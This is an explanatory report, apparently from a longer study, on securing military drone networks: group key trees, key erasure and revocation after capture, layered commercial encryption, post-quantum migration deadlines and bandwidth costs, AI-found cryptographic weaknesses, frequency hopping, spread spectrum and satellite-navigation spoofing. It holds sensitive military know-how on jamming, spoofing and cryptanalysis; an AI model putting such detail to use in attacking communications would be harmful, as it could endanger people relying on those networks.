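| One group key, plus a key for each node | 2 | 23 | All group traffic until the unit replaces the key |
| Key tree | Up to 6 | At most 9 | All group traffic until the unit replaces the keys |

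A bad radio link can keep nodes in the tree from getting all their new keys. Node 2 needs five of the nine messages, and it cannot read the later ones without the keys from the earlier ones. If each message has a 95% chance of arriving, node 2 receives all five at the first attempt only 77% of the time. Wallner and colleagues offer an alternative in which the server puts all the new keys that a set of nodes needs into one message. The messages are longer, but there are only five, and each node needs just one.

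They also point out that the tree can follow a military hierarchy, so that a platoon's branch key also serves as a key for its private traffic. If drones that fly together share a branch, the server also needs to send fewer messages when they are captured together. For example, if an enemy captures all of nodes 1–8 at once, the server sends only three messages, because the two other groups of eight still have safe keys of their own.

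The key server is the weak point, since anyone who takes it over has every key in the tree. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), an internet standard for encrypted group chat, keeps the tree but gives its branches public and private keys, so no central server has to know the secrets. According to *Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (2024), members need one service to verify their identities and another to deliver messages. *Key Establishment in the Space Environment* (2025) recommends considering MLS for satellites, partly because the members don't all have to be connected at once.

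MLS requires all members to apply changes in the same order. If jamming splits the network and the ground station in each half removes a different drone, the two halves can end up with different keys and be unable to read each other's messages when contact returns. *Ember* (2026), which describes an encrypted messaging system for mesh networks, calls MLS the consensus solution for groups but leaves group messaging for future work, because supporting it would mean rethinking the system's goals and trust assumptions. It also notes that many past weaknesses in group messaging came from unclear rules for managing the group's state rather than from the encryption itself.

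### When a drone falls into enemy hands

Suppose an enemy records a drone's encrypted traffic on Monday and captures the drone on Tuesday. If the drone agreed on a new key for each connection and erased the old ones, Monday's traffic stays secret, because the private key left on board only signs messages. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy. It protects only traffic whose keys have been erased, so machines that keep a connection open all day must periodically agree on a new key and erase the old one.

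The 1999 key tree lacks forward secrecy. The server sends new keys encrypted with older ones. An enemy who has recorded those messages and later obtains node 2's own key can decrypt them in sequence to recover the group key, and then read the old traffic. MLS avoids much of this problem because members keep replacing their keys and deleting the old ones.

The private key needs protection inside the drone. Designers can put it in a secure chip that signs data but never releases the key, so the enemy cannot copy it into other transmitters. Someone who holds a working drone may still be able to make the chip sign messages. For this reason, a drone can also erase its keys when it crashes, when somebody opens its case, on command, or after too long without contact. If the stored data is encrypted, erasing one short key makes all of it unreadable. Shrestha and colleagues list deleting sensitive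 flight data among a drone's possible emergency procedures.

Erasing keys too readily is also dangerous. If drones erase their keys after 10 minutes without contact, an enemy can disable all 20 by jamming them for 15 minutes. A timer longer than any likely period of jamming avoids this, but gives the enemy more time to try to extract the keys from a captured drone.

The other nodes also have to stop trusting drone 7. *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks* (2026) describes how a ground station might notify them. The station adds the drone to a list of revoked nodes, then signs a notice, encrypts it with the group key and broadcasts it. The captured drone can read the notice but can't forge one without the station's private key. Until the station next replaces the group key, the other drones reject the captured drone's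 messages, but the enemy can still read theirs. A unit that suspects a capture should change the group key immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled replacement.

Revocation works poorly when some nodes are out of contact. If drone 12 is behind a ridge when the notice goes out, it will still accept messages from drone 7. Rebolo and colleagues assume that an enemy will delay revocation lists on purpose. Drone 12 could refuse to deal with anyone when its list is out of date, but then jamming would stop the drones from working together. Expiry dates are a better remedy because a drone can check them without contact. With credentials that last 24 hours, a drone captured at a random moment stays trusted for 12 more hours on average, and with four-hour credentials, for two. But four-hour credentials require every node to reach the commander's system six times a day, and a unit under heavy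 jamming may not manage that.

Drone 12 also needs the new group key when it comes back. The key server can encrypt all the current keys with drone 12's own key and send them in one message. This is a good reason to give every node an individual key, even in a network that mostly uses a group key. Sending keys by radio also means the unit doesn't have to land each drone and connect a fill device. But this works only while the drone still has a safe key, so a drone that has erased all its keys has to return to its crew.

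### Certified devices and commercial products

The United States protects classified messages in two main ways. The older way uses devices that NSA has certified for the purpose, which it calls Type 1 equipment. The newer programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, uses ordinary commercial products in layers. NSA's *Capability Packages* page sets out the approved designs. For example, to connect two sites across an untrusted network, a unit runs one encrypted tunnel inside another, and the two must be independent. NSA approved a design for portable battlefield networks in July 2024 and updated its main designs in March 2026.

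A second layer is meant to protect the message if the first has a flaw. If each layer has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that the enemy can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.01%. If the two products also share some code with a 0.1% chance of a flaw that opens both, the risk rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. Buying two brands is therefore not enough if both rely on the same software. NSA also describes the programme as resting on "properly configured" layers, and using two products gives an operator twice as many settings to get wrong.

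Layered products are attractive mainly because they can be fielded quickly. Mercury Systems' *What is CSfC?* estimates that fielding them takes months, compared with years for Type 1 equipment, and Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion* makes a similar case for aircraft, ships and vehicles. Both companies sell layered products, so their claims are not neutral, but certifying a specialised device plausibly takes longer than combining approved ones. The layers also add weight and use power and radio capacity, which matters much more on a small drone than in a command vehicle.

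Most drones have enough computing power for ordinary encryption. Rebolo and colleagues review tests on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and conclude that authenticated encryption is practical on commercial drones, though it measurably increases processing and radio time. Ordinary encryption may be too demanding for smaller machines, such as a battery-powered wind sensor. NIST began looking for methods for such devices in 2013 through its *Lightweight Cryptography* project, and published the resulting standard, Ascon, in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). Ascon provides authenticated encryption and hashing, which condenses data into a short fingerprint.

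Ascon uses a 128-bit key, whereas NSA's rules for national security systems require AES with 256-bit keys. Ascon therefore suits an unclassified sensor better than a radio that carries classified orders. It also needs a fresh nonce for every message, so a sensor that loses its nonce counter when the battery runs out is no safer with Ascon than with GCM.

### The system that supplies the keys

All of these methods depend on an organisation that can make keys and deliver them on time. The US military relies largely on the Key Management Infrastructure, which the NSA runs. Units use it to order, generate and distribute keys for equipment including GPS receivers and the devices that identify friendly aircraft.

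Testers examined a new version between October 2024 and January 2025. According to DOT&E, users could order, generate and transfer keys, and the system was effective except for over-the-network keying, which delivers keys through a network. This function had worked at first, but an upgrade broke the connections. A dispersed force that lost a drone would need this function most, because it would otherwise have to carry keys to each unit by hand.

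DOT&E also judged the system not operationally suitable, citing problems with support, training and upkeep. Users reported difficulties with how the system tracked and processed their requests for help. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many units lost the keying service or for how long. The testers had not yet assessed how well the system resists cyberattack, and DOT&E expected to report on that in fiscal 2026. The published findings therefore do not show whether an intruder could steal or corrupt keys at the source.

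The Pentagon's certificate system issues certificates to people and, through a separate component, to machines such as servers and workstations. DOT&E rated the machine component not survivable against attackers of moderate capability. The programme office then corrected all but one of the problems, but it did not repeat the operational cyber test before the decision to deploy the system fully. NSA declared full deployment complete in April 2025. The corrections may well have worked, but an enemy who could obtain false certificates from such a system could pass the first check in drone 7's exchange with the command system, and a unit in the field could not easily notice.

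### What encryption does not hide or stop

An enemy who cannot read messages can still learn from when, where and how much nodes transmit. Suppose the command system receives a short burst of data each time a drone finds a target, and artillery fires two minutes later. After this happens a few times, the enemy knows what the burst means and can move its vehicles as soon as it detects one. A second tunnel helps a little by hiding which nodes inside the network are communicating.

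Sending dummy messages works better. If the server sends the command system a 200-byte packet every second, whether or not it has anything to report, the burst is hidden in a steady flow of about 17 megabytes a day. Doing the same for video from 20 drones would require transmitting at full rate all the time, which few field radios could sustain. The extra transmissions would also make the drones easier to locate.

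Encryption also stops protecting a message once it is decrypted. The command system has to decrypt the target report to display it, so malware on that machine can read the report, change what the officer sees or send false orders with a valid signature. A compromise does more damage on the machines at the top of the system. Rebolo and colleagues assume that the enemy can capture any node in the field, but that the certificate authority and the commander's own terminal stay secure. An enemy who took over either one could create nodes and permissions that every other machine would accept.

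None of these checks shows whether a genuine node's report is true. Credentials can stop drone 7 from giving orders to other drones, but if it reports a vehicle that isn't there, the command system needs independent evidence, such as another drone's view of the same road, to detect the false report.

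## What changes when quantum computers can break present encryption?

An enemy with a large quantum computer could forge drone 7's signatures and work out the secret keys that the drone and the command system agree on. The enemy could not break AES-256, the symmetric encryption that hides the target report, but could still read the report by using the key.

### What Shor's algorithm breaks

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, so one calculation can act on a huge number of inputs at once. Reading the result gives only one outcome, so the machine cannot try every key and pick the right one. It helps only with problems where wrong answers can cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to do this for problems that contain a repeating pattern.

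RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. A repeating pattern can reveal those factors, as the number 21 shows. Dividing the powers of 2 by 21 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and then 1 again, so the pattern repeats every six steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2³, or 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. For a 2,048-bit RSA number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large enough quantum computer could find its length using Shor's algorithm.

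Diffie–Hellman key exchange has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, drone 7 picked the secret number 5 and sent 3, the remainder of 2⁵ ÷ 29. Because 3 stands for 2⁵, the remainder of 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ ÷ 29 stays the same when *b* rises by 1 and *a* falls by 5. A quantum computer that finds this pattern also finds the drone's secret number, 5. Elliptic-curve keys and signatures contain the same kind of pattern.

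Longer keys help very little. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimate that factoring an *n*-bit RSA number takes roughly 0.3*n*³ basic operations, or about 2.6 billion for 2,048 bits. Doubling the key length therefore increases the attacker's work only about eightfold. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys as a solution.

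AES has no known pattern that Shor's algorithm could use. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, finds a key in about the square root of the usual number of tries. For a 256-bit key, that is 2¹²⁸ tries, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion tries a second. A 128-bit key would last about seven months at that speed, but no planned quantum computer comes near it. The message tags and key trees described earlier also remain secure, because they use only symmetric keys.

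### Recording now, decrypting later

An enemy can record a key exchange and the encrypted messages that follow it, store both for years, and decrypt the messages once it has a quantum computer. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) cites this risk as a reason to replace current methods now. Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this, because even if Drone 7 has erased its old keys, a quantum computer could recalculate them from the recorded exchange.

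The harm depends on how long the data stays sensitive. A reconnaissance drone's position is usually worthless to the enemy by the next day. An AI model update stays useful to the enemy for longer, because it could reveal which vehicles the software fails to recognise. A report that identifies an informant may need protection for decades.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for judging whether encryption will be replaced in time. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an enemy has a quantum computer that can break the present encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some of the data could be decrypted while it must still be secret.

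Suppose an army buys a radio in 2026 that uses elliptic curves and has a 20-year service life.

| Radio and its traffic | *x* | *y* | Safe only if no capable machine exists before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade possible, messages sensitive for 10 years | 10 | 20 | 2056 |
| Upgrade within five years, messages sensitive for 10 years | 10 | 5 | 2041 |
| No upgrade possible, messages sensitive for one day | 0 | 20 | 2046 |

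If a capable machine appears in 2035, *z* is nine years. Messages that must stay secret for 10 years are already at risk in that case, and upgrading the radio tomorrow would protect only messages sent after the upgrade. The rule's weakness is that nobody knows *z*. NSA says it doesn't know when such a machine will exist and that expert assessments disagree significantly.

An enemy gains nothing by storing signatures, because a forged order is useful only while some machine still accepts the old kind of signature. For signatures, *x* is therefore zero, but *y* can be the whole life of the radio.

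### How large a machine would be needed?

Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million noisy qubits and eight hours. Noisy qubits make errors, and researchers usually assume about one error per 1,000 operations. To get through billions of operations, the machine has to combine hundreds or thousands of these physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate to under a million noisy qubits.

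Elliptic curves are easier to break because their keys are shorter. In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. They withheld their circuits and instead published a mathematical proof of the circuits' properties. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent design that needed similar resources for the main step appeared openly in June, so withholding the circuits delayed others by about three months at most.

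Better algorithms account for much of the fall. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to digital currencies, compares the new design's 70–90 million basic operations with about 230 billion in a 2017 estimate, a more than 2,500-fold reduction.

Other estimates are lower because they assume better hardware. A design called Pinnacle would break RSA-2048 with under 100,000 qubits, but Babbush and colleagues point out that each qubit would need connections to ten others and the calculation would take nearly a month. They consider their own larger design more feasible. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) cites a Caltech estimate of as few as 10,000 qubits made from individual atoms. By contrast, *Quantum Horizon* cites a 2022 estimate of 317 million qubits to break elliptic-curve encryption within an hour.

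No existing quantum computer is close to breaking present encryption. *Quantum Horizon* put the best hardware in mid-2026 at roughly 1,000–1,200 physical qubits, with demonstrations of up to 96 logical qubits. Babbush and colleagues' design needs about 400 times as many physical qubits, and the Caltech design about nine times as many. The qubit count understates the difficulty, because the machine must also control errors through tens of millions of operations. Still, estimates of the qubits required have fallen so quickly that an army would be unwise to rely on the present gap.

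Running time also determines what an enemy could use the machine for. If each of the 20 drones agrees on a new key every hour, they produce 480 keys a day. A machine that needed a month per key would take 40 years to break one day's keys, so its owner would probably attack a certificate authority's signing key instead. At ten minutes per key, the owner could decrypt the whole day's traffic in a little over three days.

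### The replacement algorithms

The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) lists the public algorithms for US national security systems, which include military command networks, weapons, and systems that hold classified data.

| Task | CNSA 2.0 algorithm |
|---|---|
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Signing messages and certificates | ML-DSA-87 |
| Signing software and firmware | LMS or XMSS, or ML-DSA-87 |
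| Encrypting data | AES with a 256-bit key |
| Condensing data into a fingerprint | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

Stern (2026), presenting for NSA in March, expected no major revisions to this list during the transition.

In simplified form, ML-KEM's public key is a long list of equations with hundreds of unknowns, and the private key is the solution. The key's owner adds a small random error to each equation, because otherwise school algebra could solve them. Combining the equations to solve them also combines the errors, which grow until they hide the answer. To send a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the equations and, if the bit is 1, shifts the total by a large amount. The receiver knows the solution and can tell the large shift from the small errors. Nobody has published a fast way to solve such equations, with or without a quantum computer. ML-DSA uses related mathematics.

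LMS and XMSS rely only on hashing. To sign a yes-or-no answer, the signer picks two secret random numbers, publishes their hashes, and later reveals the first number for "yes" or the second for "no". Anyone can hash the revealed number to check it, but nobody can work backwards from the other hash to forge the opposite answer. Each pair is safe to use only once, so LMS and XMSS group many one-time keys under a single public key. The signer must record which keys it has used, much as a drone must track its nonces. This is manageable for a manufacturer that signs a few updates a year but risky for a drone that signs every minute.

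NSA gives priority to firmware, the basic software built into a device. Manufacturers often cannot update the part of a radio that checks firmware signatures, so that part stays in use as long as the radio does. The Pentagon's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) warns that an enemy with a quantum computer could forge these signatures and install potentially undetectable malware on weapons.

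### The deadlines

The US deadlines for national security systems now run as follows, though most of them allow exceptions:

- From 1 January 2027, new purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0.
- From 1 January 2028, the US body that approves commercial security products for these systems will stop accepting products for evaluation unless every cryptographic function complies, according to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*.
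- By 31 December 2030, owners must phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms.
- By 31 December 2031, systems must actually use them.

The radio bought in 2026 would therefore have to leave service after about four years of its 20-year life if nobody could upgrade it and the Pentagon granted no exception. The Pentagon strategy applies the 2030 and 2031 deadlines to all the department's systems, not only national security systems. According to the strategy, the change should be largely invisible to users of commercial cloud services but slow and costly for complicated weapons.

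President Trump's executive order of 22 June 2026 sets similar deadlines for the most important civilian systems, the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. It exempts national security systems from those deadlines but orders the head of NSA to report on their progress every year, with the first report due by 19 December 2026.

Testing may take longer than the timetable allows. NSA generally requires products that NIST has validated. *Trump Signs PQC Executive Order 14412 with Hard 2030 and 2031 Deadlines* (2026), from a consultant's website, reports that NIST's last 30 validations before January 2026 took an average of 348 days. By then, NIST had only just tested its first post-quantum product. Vendors estimate that the whole process takes 18 months or more, so a company that finds a fault late in 2029 may not have a validated replacement by the deadline.

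Allies are moving at roughly the same pace. According to the consultant's site, the timetables of the EU, Canada, Australia and India fall between 2028 and 2031. From 2027, France's cybersecurity agency will stop certifying security products that lack post-quantum methods. In September 2026, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies jointly urged organisations to prepare.

Small differences between allies still matter in a joint network. If one partner's ground station can only use elliptic curves, the others have to keep supporting them to exchange data with it, and an enemy can record that traffic to decrypt later. Under the Pentagon strategy, a mission counts as protected only when no vulnerable method remains anywhere on the data's path.

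### The cost on a narrow radio link

The new algorithms run on ordinary computers, but their keys and signatures are much larger. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 96 bytes for one made with the elliptic curve P-384. On a fibre cable the difference hardly matters. On a radio link that carries 9.6 kilobits a second, it does:

| What the link carries | With P-384 | With CNSA 2.0 |
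|---|---|---|
| One signature | 0.08 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| One signed 100-byte report from each of 20 drones | 3.3 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Certificates, signatures and keys to set up one connection | 0.6 seconds | 22 seconds |

If the 20 drones share the link and each sends one signed report a minute, each minute's new signatures would take 79 seconds to transmit, so the link could not keep up. The reports would also arrive far outside the 400-millisecond freshness window in Rebolo and colleagues' prototype. Longer messages are also less likely to arrive complete. A report with an ML-DSA-87 signature fills 19 packets of 250 bytes, and if each packet has a 95% chance of arriving, all 19 arrive on the first attempt only 38% of the time.

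The simplest remedy is for a drone to agree on its first key and exchange certificates by cable before take-off. During the flight, it then sends ordinary AES-GCM messages, each with a 16-byte tag. If it has to reconnect in the air, both sides already hold the certificates, so the exchange takes about 10 seconds instead of 22.

Drones can also sign less often. Each drone can use a shared key to tag every report it sends, then sign a single hash of the whole batch every ten minutes. For 20 drones, the signatures would take up about 13% of the link. The command system can act on the tags immediately, but an artillery unit without the shared key would have to wait up to ten minutes to check a report, and a drone shot down in the meantime would never sign its last batch. Orders to fire and reports that lead directly to a strike should probably have their own signatures, even though this delays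 them.

An army could also avoid public-key methods altogether by loading shared symmetric keys in advance. In 2024 NSA preferred pre-shared keys that followed existing standards to unvalidated post-quantum algorithms. But the Department of War's *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, a November 2025 memo, bans new commercial systems that rely on pre-shared keys for quantum resistance and requires existing ones to be phased out by the end of 2030. It exempts keys that NSA infrastructure supplies to Type 1 devices, and some methods in use since before 2010. A new commercial version of the 1999 key tree would probably fall under the ban, because it distributes keys by symmetric encryption. The ban does not affect tags made with a key that two machines agreed on using ML-KEM.

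The same memo bans quantum key distribution, which sends keys using the physics of light and needs special hardware. NSA also doesn't generally consider it practical for national security systems.

The post-quantum scheme FN-DSA has shorter signatures, about 1,280 bytes at its higher security level, which would take 1.1 seconds to send over the same link. NSA does not expect to approve FN-DSA because programmers seem more likely to make dangerous mistakes when implementing it. Another candidate, HAWK, offered similarly short signatures until an AI model found a weakness in it.

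### What AI has found

HAWK is one of nine methods still in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had effectively halved HAWK's key strength. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Researchers had already proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would permit an attack. Claude found it in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, after human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years.

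The attack cut the work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) notes that HAWK-256 is only a challenge for codebreakers and that the sizes meant for real use remain impractical to attack. But HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its original strength, which would make it much less appealing for low-bandwidth links. The attack does not work on ML-DSA or on lattice methods in general.

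Claude also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES by 200–800 times. The attack covers seven rounds of scrambling, while AES-128 has ten and AES-256 has 14. It also requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, so it poses no threat to a real network. More strikingly, Claude broke 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2⁸⁶ steps. The full cipher remains unbroken, but an army should be wary of lightweight ciphers that few experts have examined.

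The elliptic curves that NIST standardised in 2000 were generated from "seed" numbers that NSA supplied without explaining where they came from. Some cryptographers suspected that NSA had searched for seeds that produced secretly weak curves. In October, Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock in 1997–98. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that this took the model under 30 minutes. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a separate program. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody has explained why some are missing, but the finding makes a deliberate weakness much less likely. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) advises users that they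 need not change anything. The discovery doesn't extend the curves' useful life, because Shor's algorithm breaks honestly chosen curves too.

None of these results weakens an algorithm in CNSA 2.0, but they show that a model can find in days a flaw that specialists missed for years. A hostile government that found a flaw in ML-KEM would be unlikely to publish it. One precaution is a hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange, which an attacker could defeat only by breaking both. If someone found a flaw in ML-KEM in 2028, the elliptic curve would still protect the traffic until a capable quantum computer existed.

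NSA does not require hybrids for security. It has confidence in ML-KEM and argues that the added complexity can do more harm than good, because products fail more often from programming and configuration errors than from broken mathematics. NSA does expect to use a hybrid in IKEv2, a protocol for setting up encrypted tunnels, because ML-KEM-1024's public key is too large for the first message. The devices therefore set up encryption with a smaller, older key exchange, then use it to protect the ML-KEM exchange.

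Anthropic's work gives some support to both views. The attack on HAWK strengthens the case for a second algorithm, but Claude earlier found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, which is a reason to keep the code simple. With or without hybrids, an army needs radios that can switch algorithms through a software update. NSA already advises buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for such updates.

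## How can a network keep working under jamming and loss of contact?

Even the newest encryption does not make a radio signal stronger, and the receiver still has to distinguish the data from background noise. If a jammer adds enough noise, the receiver gets some bits wrong. Authenticated encryption makes the link slightly more fragile, because if error correction misses even one wrong bit, the authentication tag no longer matches and the receiver discards the whole message.

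*Edge Computing and Communications Over Untrusted Transport* (Chawla, Bishop and Tarino, 2023) warns that an enemy may also work out where encrypted traffic comes from. Two receivers can locate a transmitter by each measuring the direction of its signal and finding where the two lines cross. A one-degree error shifts a line by only about 175 metres at 10 kilometres. For this reason, Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, advises drone crews to keep their antennas and ground station away from the operator.

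A supplier can also cut an encrypted link. One Ukrainian regiment lost some of its drones because of the limits on Starshield, according to AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026).

### Spreading a signal with a secret key

The main defence against jamming is spread spectrum, which means transmitting over a much wider band of frequencies than the data needs. One way to do this is frequency hopping. Suppose drone 7 and a ground station have 1,000 channels, each 20 kHz wide, and change channel 100 times a second:

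1. Both radios hold the same secret hopping key. They synchronise their clocks and divide time into numbered slots of 10 milliseconds.
2. In each slot, both radios encrypt the slot number with the key. The result looks random, but both get the same one.
3. They divide the result by 1,000 and use the remainder as the channel number. Slot 5,001 might give channel 712, and slot 5,002 channel 38.
4. The drone sends a small piece of its message on that channel, and both radios move to the next.
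5. The ground station uses extra bits in the message to rebuild any pieces that the jammer destroyed.

An enemy who has recorded every past hop cannot predict the next one without the key. Jamming all 1,000 channels would put only a thousandth of the enemy's power on the channel in use. Jamming 100 channels at ten times that strength would destroy about a tenth of the pieces of the message, which error correction can usually repair.

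A better jammer detects each hop and follows it. If it takes one millisecond to react, it can ruin most of a 10-millisecond slot, but it will always be too late to jam a radio that hops 1,000 times a second. But faster hopping requires more accurate clocks. Unless the radios keep resynchronizing, two clocks that drift apart by one part in a million will be out of step by a full 10-millisecond slot in less than three hours, and by a one-millisecond slot in 17 minutes. The hopping key must also be protected as carefully as a group key, because an enemy who extracts it from a captured radio can follow every hop.

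Direct-sequence spreading uses the whole band at once. The sender multiplies each bit by a fast, key-generated pattern of +1s and −1s. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same pattern, which restores the data because −1 × −1 = 1. This also spreads the jammer's signal across the band, so a filter can remove most of it.

Engineers measure the benefit of spreading as processing gain, in decibels (dB):

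processing gain = 10 × log₁₀(bandwidth ÷ data rate)

Spreading a 20 kbit/s message across a 20 MHz band gives a processing gain of 10 × log₁₀(1,000), or 30 dB, so a jammer needs about 1,000 times as much power as it would without spreading. The data still has to stand out from the noise that remains. If it has to be 10 times stronger than that noise, the link can tolerate a jammer about 100 times stronger than the drone's signal at the receiver.

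Suppose a jammer could block an unspread link from 30 kilometres away. In open air, where power falls with the square of distance, spreading forces it to come much closer:

| Traffic over 20 MHz | Data rate | Processing gain | Jammer must come within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reports | 20 kbit/s | 30 dB | 0.9 km |
| Still pictures | 200 kbit/s | 20 dB | 3 km |
| Video | 2 Mbit/s | 10 dB | 9 km |

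Target reports can therefore get through jamming that stops video, which is a good reason to have the drone's own software find the vehicle and send only the result. Near the ground, hills and trees weaken signals faster than the inverse-square law predicts, so spreading the signal over a wider band shortens the jammer's effective range by less than that law would suggest.

Ukraine's small attack drones have moved in this direction. Molloy reports that many have replaced analogue video, which anyone could watch by tuning to the right frequency, with digital links that hop between frequencies. In 2023 the drones mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 MHz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover them all along the whole front. In Novyny.LIVE's *Why electronic warfare support systems take off in 2026*, the head of Kvertus,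 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare company, says the effective range of simple noise jammers is "shrinking dramatically". He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells more elaborate systems, but Molloy's interviews also suggest that their range is falling. Neither source gives the most useful figure, the share of drones that jamming still brings down.

### Making a transmitter harder to find

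Spreading also helps to hide a signal. One watt spread over 20 MHz puts a thousandth of a watt into any 20 kHz slice, so an enemy without the key may see only slightly higher noise. This lowers the probability of detection, but a nearby receiver that averages the noise for long enough can still notice the increase. Radios should therefore also transmit briefly and at the lowest power that works.

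Directional antennas help a drone avoid detection and resist jamming. An antenna that concentrates a signal 100-fold towards the ground station lets the drone transmit with a hundredth of the power, and much less of the signal reaches enemy receivers to the side. The antenna also picks up less interference from a jammer off to one side. But a small drone has little room for such an antenna and has to keep it pointed at the ground station as the drone turns.

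### False positions from satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position using the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive so weak that even a small jammer can drown them out. Spoofing, or sending false signals, can be worse because the drone keeps calculating a position, with no obvious sign that it is wrong. A signal that arrives one microsecond late makes the satellite appear 300 metres further away, so false signals with the right delays can steer a drone off course. They can also shift its clock, which frequency hopping and freshness checks depend on.

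The ordinary civilian GPS signal has a public format and no authentication, so an enemy can imitate it. Galileo, the European system, now authenticates the data in its public signal. A satellite sends a tag made with a secret key and releases the key about half a minute later. A receiver can then check the tag, but a forger would have needed the key before its release. The US military's M-code encrypts the ranging signal itself, so an enemy without the keys cannot generate it. Neither method stops jamming, and an enemy may still be able to record genuine signals and retransmit them after a delay. A drone should therefore compare its satellite position with its other sensors. If those sensors show that the drone has flown two kilometres north, it should reject a satellite position five kilometres to the east.

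Antenna arrays can resist jamming of navigation signals. They combine the signals from several small elements so that whatever comes from the jammer's direction cancels out. An array with *n* elements can generally suppress jammers in up to *n* − 1 directions. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russia's guided bombs had four-element arrays until the army began fitting eight-element ones, a change that became known in March 2024, and that 12-element arrays had appeared by April 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says 16-element arrays are now in mass production.

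Militarnyi describes an attempt by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua to measure the effect from satellite images. In an area bombed in 2025, researchers counted 704 craters, of which 285 lay outside open fields. If the bombs had fallen at random, about 218 would have landed there, so the ratio of actual to expected craters was 1.3. In a different area between May and July 2026, the ratio was between almost 2 and 3.5. The researchers think better antennas explain the change. This is plausible, but they did not know where the Russians were aiming, and the ratio would also rise if Russia had chosen more targets in villages and tree lines. The ratio fell slightly between May and July, perhaps because Ukrainian jammers were adapting.

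In *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) find that Russia's better navigation hardware has pushed Ukraine from plain jamming towards spoofing. Russia's Geran attack drones now need satellites less because they can compare the ground below with stored map images, as Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. A Ukrainian adviser quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* says that jamming over Kyiv blocks drones guided by satellite or radio, but that autonomous ones still hit the city. He gives no count of either kind.

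### More routes, and more relays to trust

If a signal can't get through directly, another node may be able to relay it. Suppose jamming blocks each of drone 7's links to the two ground stations half the time, so the drone has contact 75% of the time. Three neighbouring drones could also relay its messages, each over two links that are also blocked half the time, so each relay route works 25% of the time. All five routes fail together about 11% of the time (0.5² × 0.75³), so contact rises to 89%. This again assumes that links fail independently, but one strong jammer could block several at once.

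A mesh needs no central machine to manage it, but relaying messages uses radio capacity. A message that crosses three links on one channel takes three times as much airtime as a message that crosses one. Chawla and colleagues note that each user's data rate in a mesh falls to a small fraction of what the radio can carry.

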